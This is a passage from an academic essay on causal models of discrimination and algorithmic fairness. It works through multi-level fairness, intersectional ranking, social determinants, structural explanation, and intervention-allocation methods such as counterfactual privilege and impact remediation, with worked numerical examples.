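This answers the modularity objection as stated, because the second step no longer rules race out. Mossé and colleagues argue that the alignment should pass the test, at least roughly, because it follows a real relation between race and its constituents, and that a large failure would suggest someone had specified it wrongly. This seems optimistic. Unlike the bird, which was trained on red, employers were not trained on a philosopher's definition of race, and a definition that suits the history of segregation may group together applicants whom employers treat very differently. Mossé and colleagues do call it an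 open question whether any plausible alignment passes in many different contexts, and they consider the question largely empirical.

### One change of race, several changes of résumé

When the alignment is only roughly consistent, someone has to decide what "the effect of race" refers to. Changing Greg to Jamal changes the race that most readers would infer from a résumé. Changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may do so too. Suppose the callback rates were as follows, again with invented figures:

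| Name | Harvard | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 15% | 11% |
| Jamal | 10% | 7% |

If we start with Greg at Harvard, changing his race could mean changing his name, which lowers the score by 5 points, changing his university, which lowers it by 4, or changing both, which lowers it by 8. The high-level model has only one intervention for all three. If exact consistency held, they would all have the same effect, and it wouldn't matter which one we chose.

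An analyst could take an average, but would need some basis for choosing the weights. Someone who thinks employers may fairly prefer Harvard graduates will look only at names and report 5 points. Someone who thinks the unequal standing of the two universities is part of racial disadvantage may report 8. As in the Berkeley case, they disagree about fairness, not about the figures.

When an audit sends employers identical résumés under the names Greg and Jamal, the résumé may be typical of men called Greg but list schooling and jobs that hardly any man called Jamal has had. Comparing the two then reveals little about how employers treat most Black applicants. The comparison can still matter, for instance to an auditor who believes that Black students from mostly white schools deserve the same chances as their white classmates. But equal treatment of those two groups would not show that employers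 treat Black applicants fairly in general. Showing that would require every morally relevant comparison, including comparisons between people from the different schools that Black and white students usually attend.

Suppose that in a gender audit, a man and a woman attend the same interviews with identical résumés, both wearing make-up and a skirt. In one sense, this holds everything except gender constant, but it also compares a woman who follows the usual norms with a man who breaks them. If a single-level model includes both dress and gender, an auditor who holds dress constant has to treat it as separate from gender, which is strange when the purpose is to study gendered standards of dress. With an abstraction, the auditor can count dress as part of gender and still choose to compare two people in skirts because that comparison is interesting in itself.

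The US Supreme Court faced the same kind of choice in *Bostock* (2020), in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority reasoned that a woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so the dismissal was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost the job. An analyst could model gender with four values, for men and women who do or do not conform to gender norms, and count having a same-sex partner as not conforming. Changing someone's sexual orientation is then one way of changing their gender in the model. Consistency gives some support to this model, because a variable that lumps together gay and straight men will predict badly if employers treat them differently. But it doesn't settle whether the law should protect people from that difference in treatment.

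Mossé and colleagues concede to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that an analyst needs a theory of race or gender, and a moral view about which comparisons matter, before an experiment can show discrimination. The two sides disagree about whether causal models can include that theory, and Mossé and colleagues have the better case on this question.

### Changing the person or changing the norms

Some critics of causal models say that discrimination calls for a constitutive explanation instead of a causal one. Mossé and colleagues take an example from this literature in which a girl, Oona, is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". Her age in years hardly explains this without the norms about what children may do. Mossé and colleagues find two causal questions here. One is whether Oona could have watched the programme if she had been an adult. The other is whether she could have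 watched it as a child if the norms of childhood had been different, for instance if parents did not normally supervise what children watch.

They define two corresponding kinds of discrimination. When others treat a person worse, it is attribute discrimination if they would not have done so had that person's race alone been different, and norm discrimination if they would not have done so had race itself been constituted differently. In the formal model, the first change is represented by moving the person across a boundary that the alignment sets between groups, and the second by replacing the alignment with one in which different attributes make up race.

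The second idea is closer to Young's view. It imagines a change in society while keeping the victim the same. It resembles a proposal by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan that a person suffers discrimination if they would have had different opportunities without structural inequality. It also partly formalizes the question that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted constitutive diagrams to address.

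However, replacing the alignment is not enough. In the invented example of the two Harvard graduates, Greg's callback rate is 15 per cent and Jamal's is 10 per cent. If the analyst adopts a new alignment in which names have nothing to do with race, race no longer affects callbacks by way of names, but only because the analyst has redefined race. The low-level model is unchanged, and Jamal's rate is still 10 per cent. To improve Jamal's chances in the model, the analyst must also change the equation that describes how employers respond to names. Mossé and colleagues say that the analyst should work out how the variables would behave if the new alignment were real, which presumably includes changes of this kind. But the alignment doesn't determine those changes, which are what a reformer would want to know about.

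Norm discrimination also covers only the norms that make up a category. Some of Sandy's difficulties may come from these norms, such as the expectation that a mother will arrange her working life around her children. But the three-month deposit, the bus routes and the shortage of cheap flats are not part of being a single mother in any ordinary sense. One could follow Young and define the group by its whole position in housing, transport and employment. Then "if the group had been constituted differently" means that housing, transport and employment would have been different, and the analyst still has to specify how they would differ.

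Sandy's case would not qualify even under this broad definition. Norm discrimination, like attribute discrimination, requires someone to treat the victim worse than others, and Sandy's landlord asks every tenant for the same deposit.

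## Adding neighbourhoods, institutions and overlapping group positions

A criterion that protects only a person's group can completely miss conditions like the bus routes and deposits in Sandy's story. A small change to the test-score equation X = 60 + 10A + U shows how. Suppose that

U = 8N + E

where N is 1 for applicants from neighbourhoods with well-funded schools and 0 for everyone else, and E is whatever remains. Suppose also that N is independent of A, so both groups are equally likely to live in well-funded neighbourhoods.

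Two applicants from the disadvantaged group both have E = 5. One comes from a poorly funded neighbourhood and scores 65, and the other comes from a well-funded one and scores 73. Their values of U are 5 and 13, so a university that ranks applicants by U ranks the second higher. Although the applicants differ only in how much money their schools had, the ranking is counterfactually fair, because changing either applicant's group leaves N and E unchanged.

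The criterion would still miss the problem if neighbourhoods were segregated. Suppose 75 per cent of the advantaged group and 25 per cent of the disadvantaged group live in well-funded neighbourhoods, and E averages zero. The group averages are then 76 and 62. Subtracting the group average leaves our two applicants with 3 and 11, still eight points apart. This correction removes the average difference in funding between the groups but not the differences within each group.

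### Fairness at two levels

The obvious remedy is to protect N as well as A. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021) develop this idea in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*. Their models include a protected attribute of the individual, such as sex, and a protected macro-level attribute, which describes something larger, such as a neighbourhood or a country. A decision is fair to someone if they would have received the same decision with advantaged treatment at both levels. In the test-score example, this means setting both A and N to 1. Both applicants then have a counterfactual score of 60 + 10 + 8 + 5 = 83, and the university ranks them equally.

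A macro-level attribute can also influence an individual one. For example, Mhasawade and Chunara suggest that a neighbourhood's economic position affects how much racial discrimination its residents perceive, which may affect whether they smoke. A model that treats neighbourhood and perceived discrimination as unconnected attributes of a person omits this route. As in the path-specific methods, the analyst decides which routes are unfair. Their method then estimates the effect along those routes and subtracts it from the prediction, assuming that all the equations are linear.

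Mhasawade and Chunara tested the method on simulated data, in ten runs with 2,000 people each. When they corrected for both levels, changing people's attributes in the model hardly changed the predictions, and accuracy fell from 94.5 to 91.5 per cent. When they corrected only for the individual attribute, or treated the neighbourhood as another individual attribute, actual and counterfactual predictions still differed by 0.7 to 0.9 on average. As in the law school experiment, the simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions, so the result shows only how much unfairness can remain when an analyst ignores a level.

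For their real data, Mhasawade and Chunara used the census income records that Nabi and Shpitser also used, which don't include neighbourhoods. They used nationality as the macro-level attribute and treated the most common nationality as the advantaged one. Correcting for nationality, sex and marital status together gave an accuracy of 77.92 per cent, less than one percentage point below the 78.87 per cent for correcting for sex alone. But the records give only each person's nationality, not which laws, schools or employers put some nationalities at a disadvantage.

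The framework also excludes macro-level attributes calculated from individuals' data, such as a neighbourhood's average income. A resident's income helps determine the average, and the average affects what the resident can earn, so the causal graph would contain a cycle. Mhasawade and Chunara's main example, neighbourhood socioeconomic status, seems to break this rule, since researchers usually measure it from residents' incomes, jobs and education.

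Removing a neighbourhood's influence from a prediction can hurt the people who live there. Mhasawade and Chunara cite research in which patients from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to return to hospital after sepsis than other patients with the same individual risk factors. A hospital that predicts readmissions to plan home visits needs that information. If it predicts what would have happened had the patients lived in a better neighbourhood, it will send too few nurses to the patients at greatest risk. The correction makes more sense in university admissions, where the score should measure the applicant rather than their school's budget.

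### Overlapping groups

People also belong to several groups at once. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out that an institution can appear fair to women and fair to Black people while being unfair to Black women. Suppose that 37 per cent of a company's applicants are women, 37 per cent are Black, and 14 per cent are Black women. If the company hires 26 white men, 37 white women and 37 Black men, its hires match the applicants' proportions of women and of Black people but include no Black women. Most fair ranking methods handle protected attributes one at a time, according to *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025).

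Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, model the overlap with an interaction term. In their main example, a moving company ranks job applicants by a qualification score Y:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + η₁G + η₂R + η₃GR + ε

G is 1 for women, R is 1 for Black applicants, and their product GR is 1 only for Black women. X is the ability to lift weights, and ε is whatever else affects the individual's score. Suppose the coefficients on G, R and GR are η₁ = −4, η₂ = −3 and η₃ = −2. Compared with white men of equal lifting ability, white women then score 4 points lower on average, Black men 3 points lower, and Black women 9 points lower, which is 2 more than the other two gaps combined.

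To produce a fair ranking, Yang and colleagues estimate the equations, calculate the score each applicant would have had as a member of one reference group, and sort applicants by that score. They call the choice of reference group "essentially arbitrary". In this equation it doesn't affect the ranking, because changing the group shifts everyone's score by the same amount. It could matter in a model where, for instance, experience raised men's scores more than women's.

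The analyst also has to decide whether lifting ability is a resolving variable, meaning one whose influence they accept as fair. Yang and colleagues allow it to be resolving for sex but not for race. In their simulation of 2,000 applicants, sex affected lifting ability but race did not, and both sex and race affected the score directly. White men made up 40 per cent of the applicants but 62 to 64 per cent of those at the top of the original ranking, while Black women made up 14 per cent of the applicants but 3 to 9 per cent of those at the top.

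After a correction that accepted differences in lifting ability, white men's share of the top places was slightly larger than their share of the applicants, and Black men's was one and a half times their share of the applicants. This looks like an overcorrection, because race had no effect on lifting ability in the simulation. Removing race's direct effect should therefore have put Black and white men at the top at the same rate.

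In real data from Florida, the results depended greatly on which influences were treated as fair. Yang and colleagues ranked 4,162 defendants, all with at least one prior arrest, for release or support services. When they treated the number of prior arrests as a product of discrimination, Black defendants filled all of the first 500 places.

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020), an earlier version of the work, uses a medical example to show why interaction terms are useful. The researchers ranked 15,675 people by how much health care they had used, to choose whom to help first. White women were the most likely to get a top place, and Black women the least likely. A model without an interaction term would have trouble producing this pattern, because it would give being a woman the same effect on the score for both races.

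This improves on treating race and sex separately, but it keeps only part of intersectionality theory. The earlier version described the coefficients as effects of "structural oppression", and the published version changed this to "disadvantage". The weaker word suits the equation better, because the same calculation can be applied to groups that few people would call oppressed. Yang and colleagues use it for Black women, but also for 51 American computer science departments, with small departments in the South East as the disadvantaged group.

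An interaction term measures the size of an extra disadvantage but does not identify its source. Suppose a factory gives its office jobs only to white people and its shop-floor jobs only to men. White women can work in the office and Black men can work on the shop floor, but Black women can do neither. In an equation for who gets a job, sex alone and race alone have no effect, and the whole exclusion appears in the interaction term. Dropping either hiring rule would end the exclusion, but neither rule appears in the equation.

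Yang and colleagues agree that intersectionality is more than an interaction term, and describe it as a framework for analysing power and oppression in social relations. They also argue that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who assumes that the world is already less unfair, for example by labelling an influence as resolving. This is a sensible default, because an unquestioned influence can conceal a lot of injustice. But it applies only to the variables in a model, which don't include the factory's hiring rules.

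### What counts as a social determinant

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, want to put conditions like school funding at the centre of fairness research. They define a social determinant by three requirements:

- It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood, an institution or a policy, and everyone in that context has the same value.
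- It differs between contexts largely because of social forces such as investment and institutional policy. Pollution can qualify, since social forces affect where it ends up.
- If an analyst calculates it by averaging over people, the boundary of the group must come from outside and not from those people's characteristics.

Tang and colleagues apply the requirements to American neighbourhoods, where redlining has tied race and place together:

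| Variable | Describes a context? | Social forces shape it? | Boundary independent of residents? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | No | – | – | Protected attribute |
| ZIP code | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial make-up of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for a protected attribute |
| Racial make-up of a ZIP code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
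| School funding per pupil in a ZIP code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

Distinguishing a ZIP code from school funding is useful because a government can improve the schools or the air in a ZIP code, but not the ZIP code itself. Tang and colleagues also allow averages over residents, which Mhasawade and Chunara do not.

The third requirement is harder to defend. The people who made the redlining maps drew district boundaries according to residents' race, so the racial make-up of a district partly repeats how they drew the line. That is a reason for caution, but it downgrades the statistic because of the very injustice that an auditor would want to study. If a city drew its school districts with race in mind, their average test scores would fail the requirement too. (A variable recording how lenders rated a district would presumably pass, because it isn't an average over residents.)

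Tang and colleagues define a protected attribute as intrinsic to the individual, and this part of their scheme conflicts with Young's positional account of groups.

### A quota that ignores neighbourhoods

Tang and colleagues use a model of university admissions to argue that a remedy aimed only at race can create new injustice. Applicants live in a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are more likely than others to live in the poor one. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared on average, but within each region race makes no difference to preparation. A selective college reserves places for minority applicants. The multiplier η is the number of reserved places divided by the number that would match the minority's share of applicants.

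The theorem compares minority applicants from the rich region with other applicants from the poor region. It states that the latter need a higher score to get in unless

max (F_rich / F_poor) ≥ n₂η / [n₁(1 − η) + n₂]

F_rich and F_poor are the proportions of applicants from the rich and poor regions who reach a given score. The left side is the largest ratio between these proportions at any score. There are n₁ minority applicants and n₂ others.

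Suppose that 200 minority applicants and 800 others compete for 100 places. The minority's proportional share is 20 places, but the college reserves 30, so η is 1.5. The right side is then 800 × 1.5 / (200 × −0.5 + 800) = 1,200 / 700, or about 1.71. If applicants from the rich region are always less than 1.71 times as likely to reach a given score, the quota puts the poorer non-minority applicants at a disadvantage. Reserving 40 places raises the figure to 2.67, so the rich region's advantage would have to be larger to meet the condition.

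Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the quota is more likely to cause the harm as the two regions become more equal. Their proof, however, also assumes that the college admits the same proportion of each group from both regions, which in this example means 15 per cent of minority applicants and 8.75 per cent of others. If 15 per cent of the rich region's applicants reach some score but only 5 per cent of the poor region's do, a non-minority applicant from the poor region can get in with a lower score. If 10 per cent of the poor region's applicants reach it, that applicant needs a higher score.

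A quota based on race alone doesn't require equal proportions from each region, so a college would more naturally set one minimum score for minority applicants and another for everyone else. Under the model's other assumptions, the minimum for minority applicants is lower whenever the college reserves more than a proportional share of places for them, however unequal the regions are. The harm to poorer non-minority applicants therefore occurs under more conditions than the theorem covers, but the paradox disappears.

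Whether this harm is a new injustice also depends on the assumption that race makes no difference within a region. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out racism inside schools. If minority students in the rich region faced such racism, a lower minimum score might compensate them for it.

The US Supreme Court ruled strict racial quotas unconstitutional in 1978, so the model describes a policy that American universities can't use. Tang and colleagues also analyse plans that guarantee places to the best students from every school, such as the one in Texas. In their model, these plans move places from the rich region to the poor one without regard to race. This is closer to a structural remedy than a racial quota, although it leaves the poor region's schools unchanged.

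### Incomes and cancer screening

Tang and colleagues use 2023 census records from California to show how much income varies within a group. They grouped areas by the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks places by socio-economic disadvantage. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in areas with low deprivation, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in areas with high deprivation. A model that records only race and sex would treat all these women as being in the same position.

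The figures don't show that living in a deprived area lowers a woman's income. Women with low incomes can often only afford to live in cheaper areas, and low income is part of what makes an area count as deprived. Each area also has at least 100,000 residents, so it probably contains several quite different neighbourhoods.

Tang and colleagues also trained models to predict income and then enforced demographic parity by race. One model that included the index as an input had an overall racial gap of only 1.7 percentage points, but in the most deprived areas it predicted a high income for 54 per cent of white residents and 36 per cent of Asian residents. Adding a context variable did not make the model fair in each context, and this could not be seen from the overall gap.

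The medical example uses records from OSF HealthCare, a group of hospitals and clinics, covering about 45,000 patients from 2012 to 2022. At the median, white women in the poorest areas had their first breast cancer screening nearly five years later than white women in the richest areas. The organisation applies the same screening guideline everywhere, so something else must explain the gap, possibly poor transport or scarce clinics.

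To estimate what earlier screening could achieve, Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 women in each type of area and assigned cancer to some of them at ages that matched national rates. They then allocated 10,000 screenings. When all of these went to women in the poor area at the ages usual there, there were 1,367 early detections on average. When the women were screened at the ages usual in the rich area instead, there were 1,461, about 7 per cent more.

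The simulation has no variables for bus routes, clinics or time off work. It replaces one set of screening ages with another, so it doesn't show that any particular reform would bring about the change. It assumes regular screening after the first and counts a detection as early whenever the first screening comes no later than the year the cancer begins, so starting screening younger raises the count almost by definition. It leaves out false alarms and deaths. Tang and colleagues warn against using it to draw causal conclusions about structural barriers. The simulation does estimate how much the age gap might matter, which is useful to a health service deciding whether to look for the causes.

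### Do existing methods already cover this?

Tang and colleagues consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a social determinant is technically just another protected attribute, because a computer scientist can treat neighbourhoods as different sources of data and train a predictor that works equally fairly in all of them. They answer that this approach takes the neighbourhoods as given, while they want to find the conditions that made the neighbourhoods different.

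The objection seems right for correcting a prediction. Subtracting 8N from a test score is the same operation as subtracting 10A. Tang and colleagues' "Social Determinant Parity", which compares predictions across levels of deprivation, is demographic parity with deprivation in place of race. Their answer is much better when the aim is to decide what to change, because a government can alter school funding.

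The other objection is that the causal effects of race already include social determinants. An arrow from race to education may stand for segregated housing and underfunded schools, or the analyst may include these as intermediate steps. Tang and colleagues reply that such a model is still used to examine what would happen if a person's race were different, not if the schools were better funded. They add that some determinants aren't effects of race.

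The test-score example supports them. When N is independent of A, the effect of A is 10 points and includes none of the 8 points that come from funding. In the segregated version, where 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other live in well-funded neighbourhoods, the gap is 14 points, 4 of which come from funding. But funding the poor neighbourhoods properly would give each of their residents 8 more points, whichever group they belonged to, and the effect of A alone isn't enough to work out that figure.

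The claim that race is not a plausible cause of environmental conditions needs a qualification. One resident's race doesn't cause a neighbourhood's pollution, but it can affect which neighbourhood that person ends up in. Redlining shows that a neighbourhood's racial makeup can also affect investment there. These two effects are easy to confuse in a model of individuals, because the model records the neighbourhood's condition as a fact about each person.

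Context variables can also be abused. A lender forbidden to consider race could use neighbourhood deprivation instead and present the choice as neutral. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend using social determinants to audit contexts, and using them in decisions about individuals only with a clear, documented reason. Institutions that followed this advice would have to justify many uses of Mhasawade and Chunara's method.

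### The structure or a trace of it?

A variable such as N might be part of the social structure, or only a trace that the structure leaves in the data. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) gives the example of a dog treat stuffed into a ball, which is thrown and rolls into a gully. The fact that the treat was inside the ball explains where it ended up better than a detailed account of its path does, because the treat would still have ended up in the gully with a stronger wind or a different spin. Similarly, we can sometimes explain what people do by the larger arrangement they are part of.

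Haslanger takes a social example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. An instructor decides in advance that a class of fifty will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her paper is the best and only one A is available. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful paper doesn't fully explain her grade, since other students might have done so too. A variable for "graded on a curve" could account for the low average grade in this class, but it couldn't represent the fact that Mary's A prevents Bob from getting one. To represent that, a model has to make each student's grade depend on everyone else's work, which is a case of interference.

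Haslanger also distinguishes a position in a structure from the person who occupies it. In her example, Lisa and Larry are equally talented and free of prejudice about gender roles. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare. Women in their community earn 75 per cent of what men earn, so it is reasonable for Lisa, rather than Larry, to give up her job. Mona, whose upbringing and personality are very different from Lisa's, may well do the same in that position. Employers see women leaving and become reluctant to trust them with demanding jobs, so the wage gap continues.

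For Haslanger, a social structure is a network of relations that practices create. A practice combines resources with shared ways of understanding and using them. By this standard, a ZIP code is only a trace, but school funding is more than that because money for schools is a resource. N still leaves out the rest of the practice, including the rules that distribute the money and the beliefs that lead parents to seek out certain districts.

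Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, argues that ordinary causal variables can represent structure. Ross keeps Haslanger's idea that structures constrain people but rejects the idea that they explain in the way a whole explains its parts. A person belongs to many wholes, such as a family, a church and the population of the Earth, and most of them explain nothing about a given event. And when a treat is inside a ball, nobody can move the ball without moving the treat, so the ball's position is not a separate cause of the treat's position.

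Ross's main example, which also comes from Haslanger, is Jason, a poor man who takes the first bus of the day to a factory job that starts at six. The city cuts the route, he can't get to work on time, and he loses the job. Let T be 1 if the bus runs and 0 if it doesn't. If T had been 1, Jason would have kept his job, so T is a cause in the ordinary sense. Variables can represent public policies or the number of grocery shops in a district in the same way.

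Ross calls a factor like the bus service a causal constraint. It limits which outcomes are possible and shapes an outcome without triggering it. It also changes slowly compared with people's decisions, and we usually think of it as external to the process it limits. Individual choice still matters, because the result depends on both Jason's willingness to work and the bus service, just as a torch needs both a battery and someone to switch it on.

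On Ross's account, school funding and the number of months' rent in Sandy's deposit both count as structure if changing them would change people's outcomes. The Area Deprivation Index fits this account less well, because a city could improve a neighbourhood's ranking by raising wages, building better housing or driving poor residents out, and these would affect current residents very differently. Weinberger found the same ambiguity in interventions on race. Replacing race with a context variable therefore helps only if the variable describes something specific enough to change.

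Ross concentrates on resources and material conditions over periods too short for individuals to change the structure. This fits Jason's case, since he can't restore a bus route before his next shift, and Lisa's in the month when she leaves her job. Over twenty years, however, decisions like hers help to keep women's wages low. The wage gap is therefore both a cause of Lisa's decision and a result of many earlier ones. A model that includes it as a fixed 75 per cent can explain why she leaves but not why the gap lasts.

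## Modelling interventions that change social conditions

A university decides whom to admit, but what its graduates earn five years later also depends on employers, some of whom discriminate. Counterfactual fairness constrains only the university's own predictions. Two years after proposing counterfactual fairness, the same four researchers asked how an institution should act when it controls only some of the causes of an outcome (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019, *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*).

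### From fair predictions to fair effects

"Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts" (Kusner et al., 2019) defines an impact as a real-world event caused both by decisions that somebody controls and by other factors that nobody in the model controls and that may be biased. For example, a university can adjust its prediction of an applicant's salary until the prediction satisfies a fairness criterion. The applicant's actual salary is an impact, which the university can influence only through interventions such as admitting the applicant or offering a grant.

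Zᵢ is 1 if person i receives the intervention and 0 if not, and z is the list of these decisions for everyone. Yᵢ is the impact on person i, where higher is better. Yᵢ may depend on all of z because of interference, which means that an intervention on one person changes another person's outcome. Many causal studies assume there is no interference, but the 2019 method allows it between neighbours, so a family's prospects can depend on who else on the street gets help. This restores some of the influence between individuals and communities that, according to Tang and colleagues, causal models of fairness mostly leave out.

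Counterfactual privilege is the amount by which someone's expected outcome is better because of the group they belong to. The method requires it to stay below a limit τ:

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] < τ

The first term is the outcome the model predicts for person i under the decisions z. The second is the outcome for the same person under the same decisions if they had belonged to group a′. The institution looks for the list z that produces the largest total benefit within its budget while keeping every person's privilege below τ. The institution also chooses τ, and a smaller τ sets a stricter limit.

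### A subsidy for one of two neighbours

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with two people who live in the same neighbourhood and have the same qualifications. One belongs to a racial majority and the other to a minority. The US housing department can afford to help one of them move somewhere with better transport. When one person leaves, others follow, property prices fall, and the neighbour who stays behind loses out. Their annual incomes five years later would be:

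| Who gets the subsidy | Majority neighbour | Minority neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority neighbour | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Minority neighbour | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |

A department that looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer either allocation. Kusner and colleagues calculate privilege by treating each neighbour as the other's counterfactual self, since the two differ only in race. If the majority neighbour gets the subsidy, that person's privilege is $100,000 − $10,000 = $90,000. If the minority neighbour gets it, that person's privilege is $50,000 − $60,000 = −$10,000. With τ set to zero, only the second allocation satisfies the constraint.

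The constraint is deliberately one-sided. If it limited differences in both directions, the second allocation would also fail, because it would count as a difference of $10,000. The department would then be withholding help from a minority applicant because that person would have done even better as a member of the majority.

The arithmetic does not quite follow the formula, though. The formula changes a person's race and keeps the decisions z the same, so a majority neighbour with the subsidy should be compared with a minority person who also has it, and who earns $50,000, not $10,000. The privilege is therefore $50,000, and the remaining $40,000 is the difference that the subsidy makes to the minority neighbour. The formula also applies to the person who does not get the subsidy. Under the second allocation, the majority neighbour earns $60,000 without it and a minority person without it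 would earn $10,000, so the privilege is again $50,000. (This assumes that the other neighbour's race makes no difference.) Neither allocation satisfies the constraint when τ is zero, so the constraint gives no reason to choose between them. Giving the subsidy to the minority neighbour still seems right, for the simpler reason that it leaves nobody earning $10,000 a year.

An earlier version of the example fits the formula better. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) suppose that moving raises anyone's income over ten years by $100,000, and that discrimination adds another $50,000 for a majority person. Maximising total income would give the subsidy to the majority neighbour, who would then have a privilege of $50,000. If the minority neighbour gets it instead, that person's privilege is −$50,000 and the majority neighbour's is zero, so any positive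 τ up to $50,000 selects the minority neighbour. A two-sided limit in the same range would reject both allocations and leave the subsidy unspent.

The minority neighbour still gains $50,000 less from moving than a majority person would. The 2018 paper takes the equation behind this difference as given, so a policymaker can change only its inputs, such as who gets the subsidy. If an intervention helps both groups equally and one group starts with a fixed advantage, no allocation reduces the privilege. Kusner and colleagues comment that no algorithm can solve this, and that somebody has to design a better intervention.

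### Calculus teachers in New York

For a test on real data, Kusner and colleagues imagined that the US Department of Education would pay for calculus teachers at 25 of 345 New York City high schools to raise the share of students who take a college entrance exam. Their equation for a school's exam-taking rate uses the proportions of Black, Hispanic and white students, the number of full-time counsellors, and whether the school offers advanced courses. It also includes interference between schools, because students can often take a class at a nearby school. A calculus course can therefore help students at the five nearest schools, with a larger effect at closer schools.

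Without the privilege constraint, 23 of the 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. The fitted equation lets the benefit of a calculus course vary with a school's racial make-up, so an institution that maximises the total benefit sends teachers where the estimated benefit is largest. With a strict constraint, the teachers went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools. As the researchers relaxed the constraint, majority-white schools received teachers again.

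The counterfactual here is about a school rather than a person. For each school, the researchers calculated what the exam-taking rate would be if its students were all Black, all Hispanic, or all white. They chose these extremes to find the largest effect race could have.

When the model changes the race of a school's students, it keeps the school's location, neighbours, counsellors and advanced courses the same. Suppose a mostly Black school has one counsellor and a mostly white school has four because richer parents campaigned for them. The imagined all-white version of the first school still has one counsellor, so the measure does not count the second school's extra counsellors as privilege. But the equation omits family income, so if white families in the data are richer, it attributes the effect of their money to race, and the measure counts that effect as privilege. The measure therefore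 leaves out some of the institutional resources that a structural account would put first, and includes the effects of unrecorded differences between racial groups.

The counterfactual also doesn't specify how the school came to be all white. If the city had redrawn its admission zones, the students who left would now be at neighbouring schools, but the calculation leaves those schools unchanged. If white families had moved into the district, rents and perhaps school budgets would have changed too. Anyone who accepts the modularity objection would reject the counterfactual outright, but those who don't still need to know which of these histories it represents.

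### Groups without a counterfactual about race

In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) start from a measured disparity that they consider unfair and look for the interventions that would reduce it most. They call this impact remediation. It avoids the problem because they never ask what would happen if someone's race were different.

Their method treats social categories as partitions, which divide a population into groups that do not overlap. It divides the same people twice. One partition shows whom each intervention reaches, for example the students of a particular school. The other shows the groups whose outcomes the analyst wants to compare. The method assumes only that a category consists of some people. They need not share any attribute, and the category need not cause anything. This fits Young's view that no list of shared attributes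 defines a social group. However, Young defines a group by positions, which a partition does not represent.

If μₖ(z) is the expected average outcome for everyone in group k after the interventions z, the aim is to minimise

δ(z) = Σ |μₖ(z) − μₖ′(z)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of groups, and the number of interventions must stay within the budget. In a small example, a company finds that men and women at two universities apply for its jobs at rates 8 percentage points apart. It can host one careers stall, and students may visit either university's fair. A stall at the first university would leave the gap at about 8 points, and a stall at the second would reduce it to 6, so the company chooses the second.

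To compare their method with the 2019 one, Bynum and colleagues also studied the allocation of calculus teachers in New York. They collected data on 490 public schools for 2017–18, including entrance exam-taking rates for seven racial and ethnic categories. About 25 per cent of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students took an entrance exam, compared with 40 per cent of Asian students, whom the 2019 study did not include as a group. They then used each method to allocate 100 teachers. The percentages in the table are relative changes in exam-taking rates.

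| Method | Disparity δ | Black students | White students | Two or more races | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new teachers | 1.429 | – | – | – | – |
| Impact remediation | 1.386 | +1.76% | +0.42% | −1.35% | +0.66% |
| Impact remediation, no group worse off | 1.394 | +1.78% | +0.74% | 0 | +0.85% |
| 2019 method, strictest possible limit | 1.435 | +1.20% | +1.46% | +0.43% | +0.95% |

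The 2019 method produced the largest overall benefit but slightly increased the disparity. This is unsurprising, because it maximises total benefit and Bynum and colleagues judged it by the quantity that their own method minimises. The privilege limit also had very little effect here. The strictest limit that any allocation could satisfy was 0.567, or nearly 57 percentage points of exam-taking. This figure is probably so large because the counterfactuals are extreme. The equation has to predict results for a school whose students all belong to a category that is rare in every real school.

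Impact remediation reduced the disparity by only 3 per cent. The average gap across the 21 pairs of groups fell from about 6.8 percentage points to 6.6. The objective weights every pair of groups equally, whatever the groups' sizes. The exam-taking rate of American Indian students, a small group in New York, rose by 5.3 per cent, far more than any other group's.

The fall among students of two or more races raises concerns about both the objective and the equations. An objective that measures only gaps can improve when a better-off group does worse, which is why Bynum and colleagues offer a version with a constraint against harming any group. But it is hard to see how hiring a calculus teacher would stop anyone from taking an exam, so the fitted equation may reflect a pattern in the data that calculus courses did not cause. Bynum and colleagues say that fully understanding such harms would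 require a closer analysis of the model, and they present the study as a demonstration, not as advice to the city.

The choice of groups also affects which schools the method selects. Dividing students by sex as well as race, which made 14 groups, changed the selection considerably.

### A smaller gap with the same cause

The two methods can give different answers about whether an intervention has worked. Suppose that scores follow the test-score equation X = 60 + 10A + U and that a tutoring scheme adds 5 points to the score of anyone who attends. If everyone in the disadvantaged group attends and nobody else does, the gap between the group averages falls from 10 points to 5, and δ halves. Counterfactual privilege stays at 10 points, because an advantaged applicant without tutoring would have scored 10 points less if they had been disadvantaged and still had no tutoring.

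Both results are informative. The tutored applicants are better off, and some will get university places they would otherwise have missed. But whatever caused the ten-point loss is still operating, and the full gap will return if the funding stops. Someone who looked only at δ could not tell this scheme from a school reform that halved the disadvantage itself.

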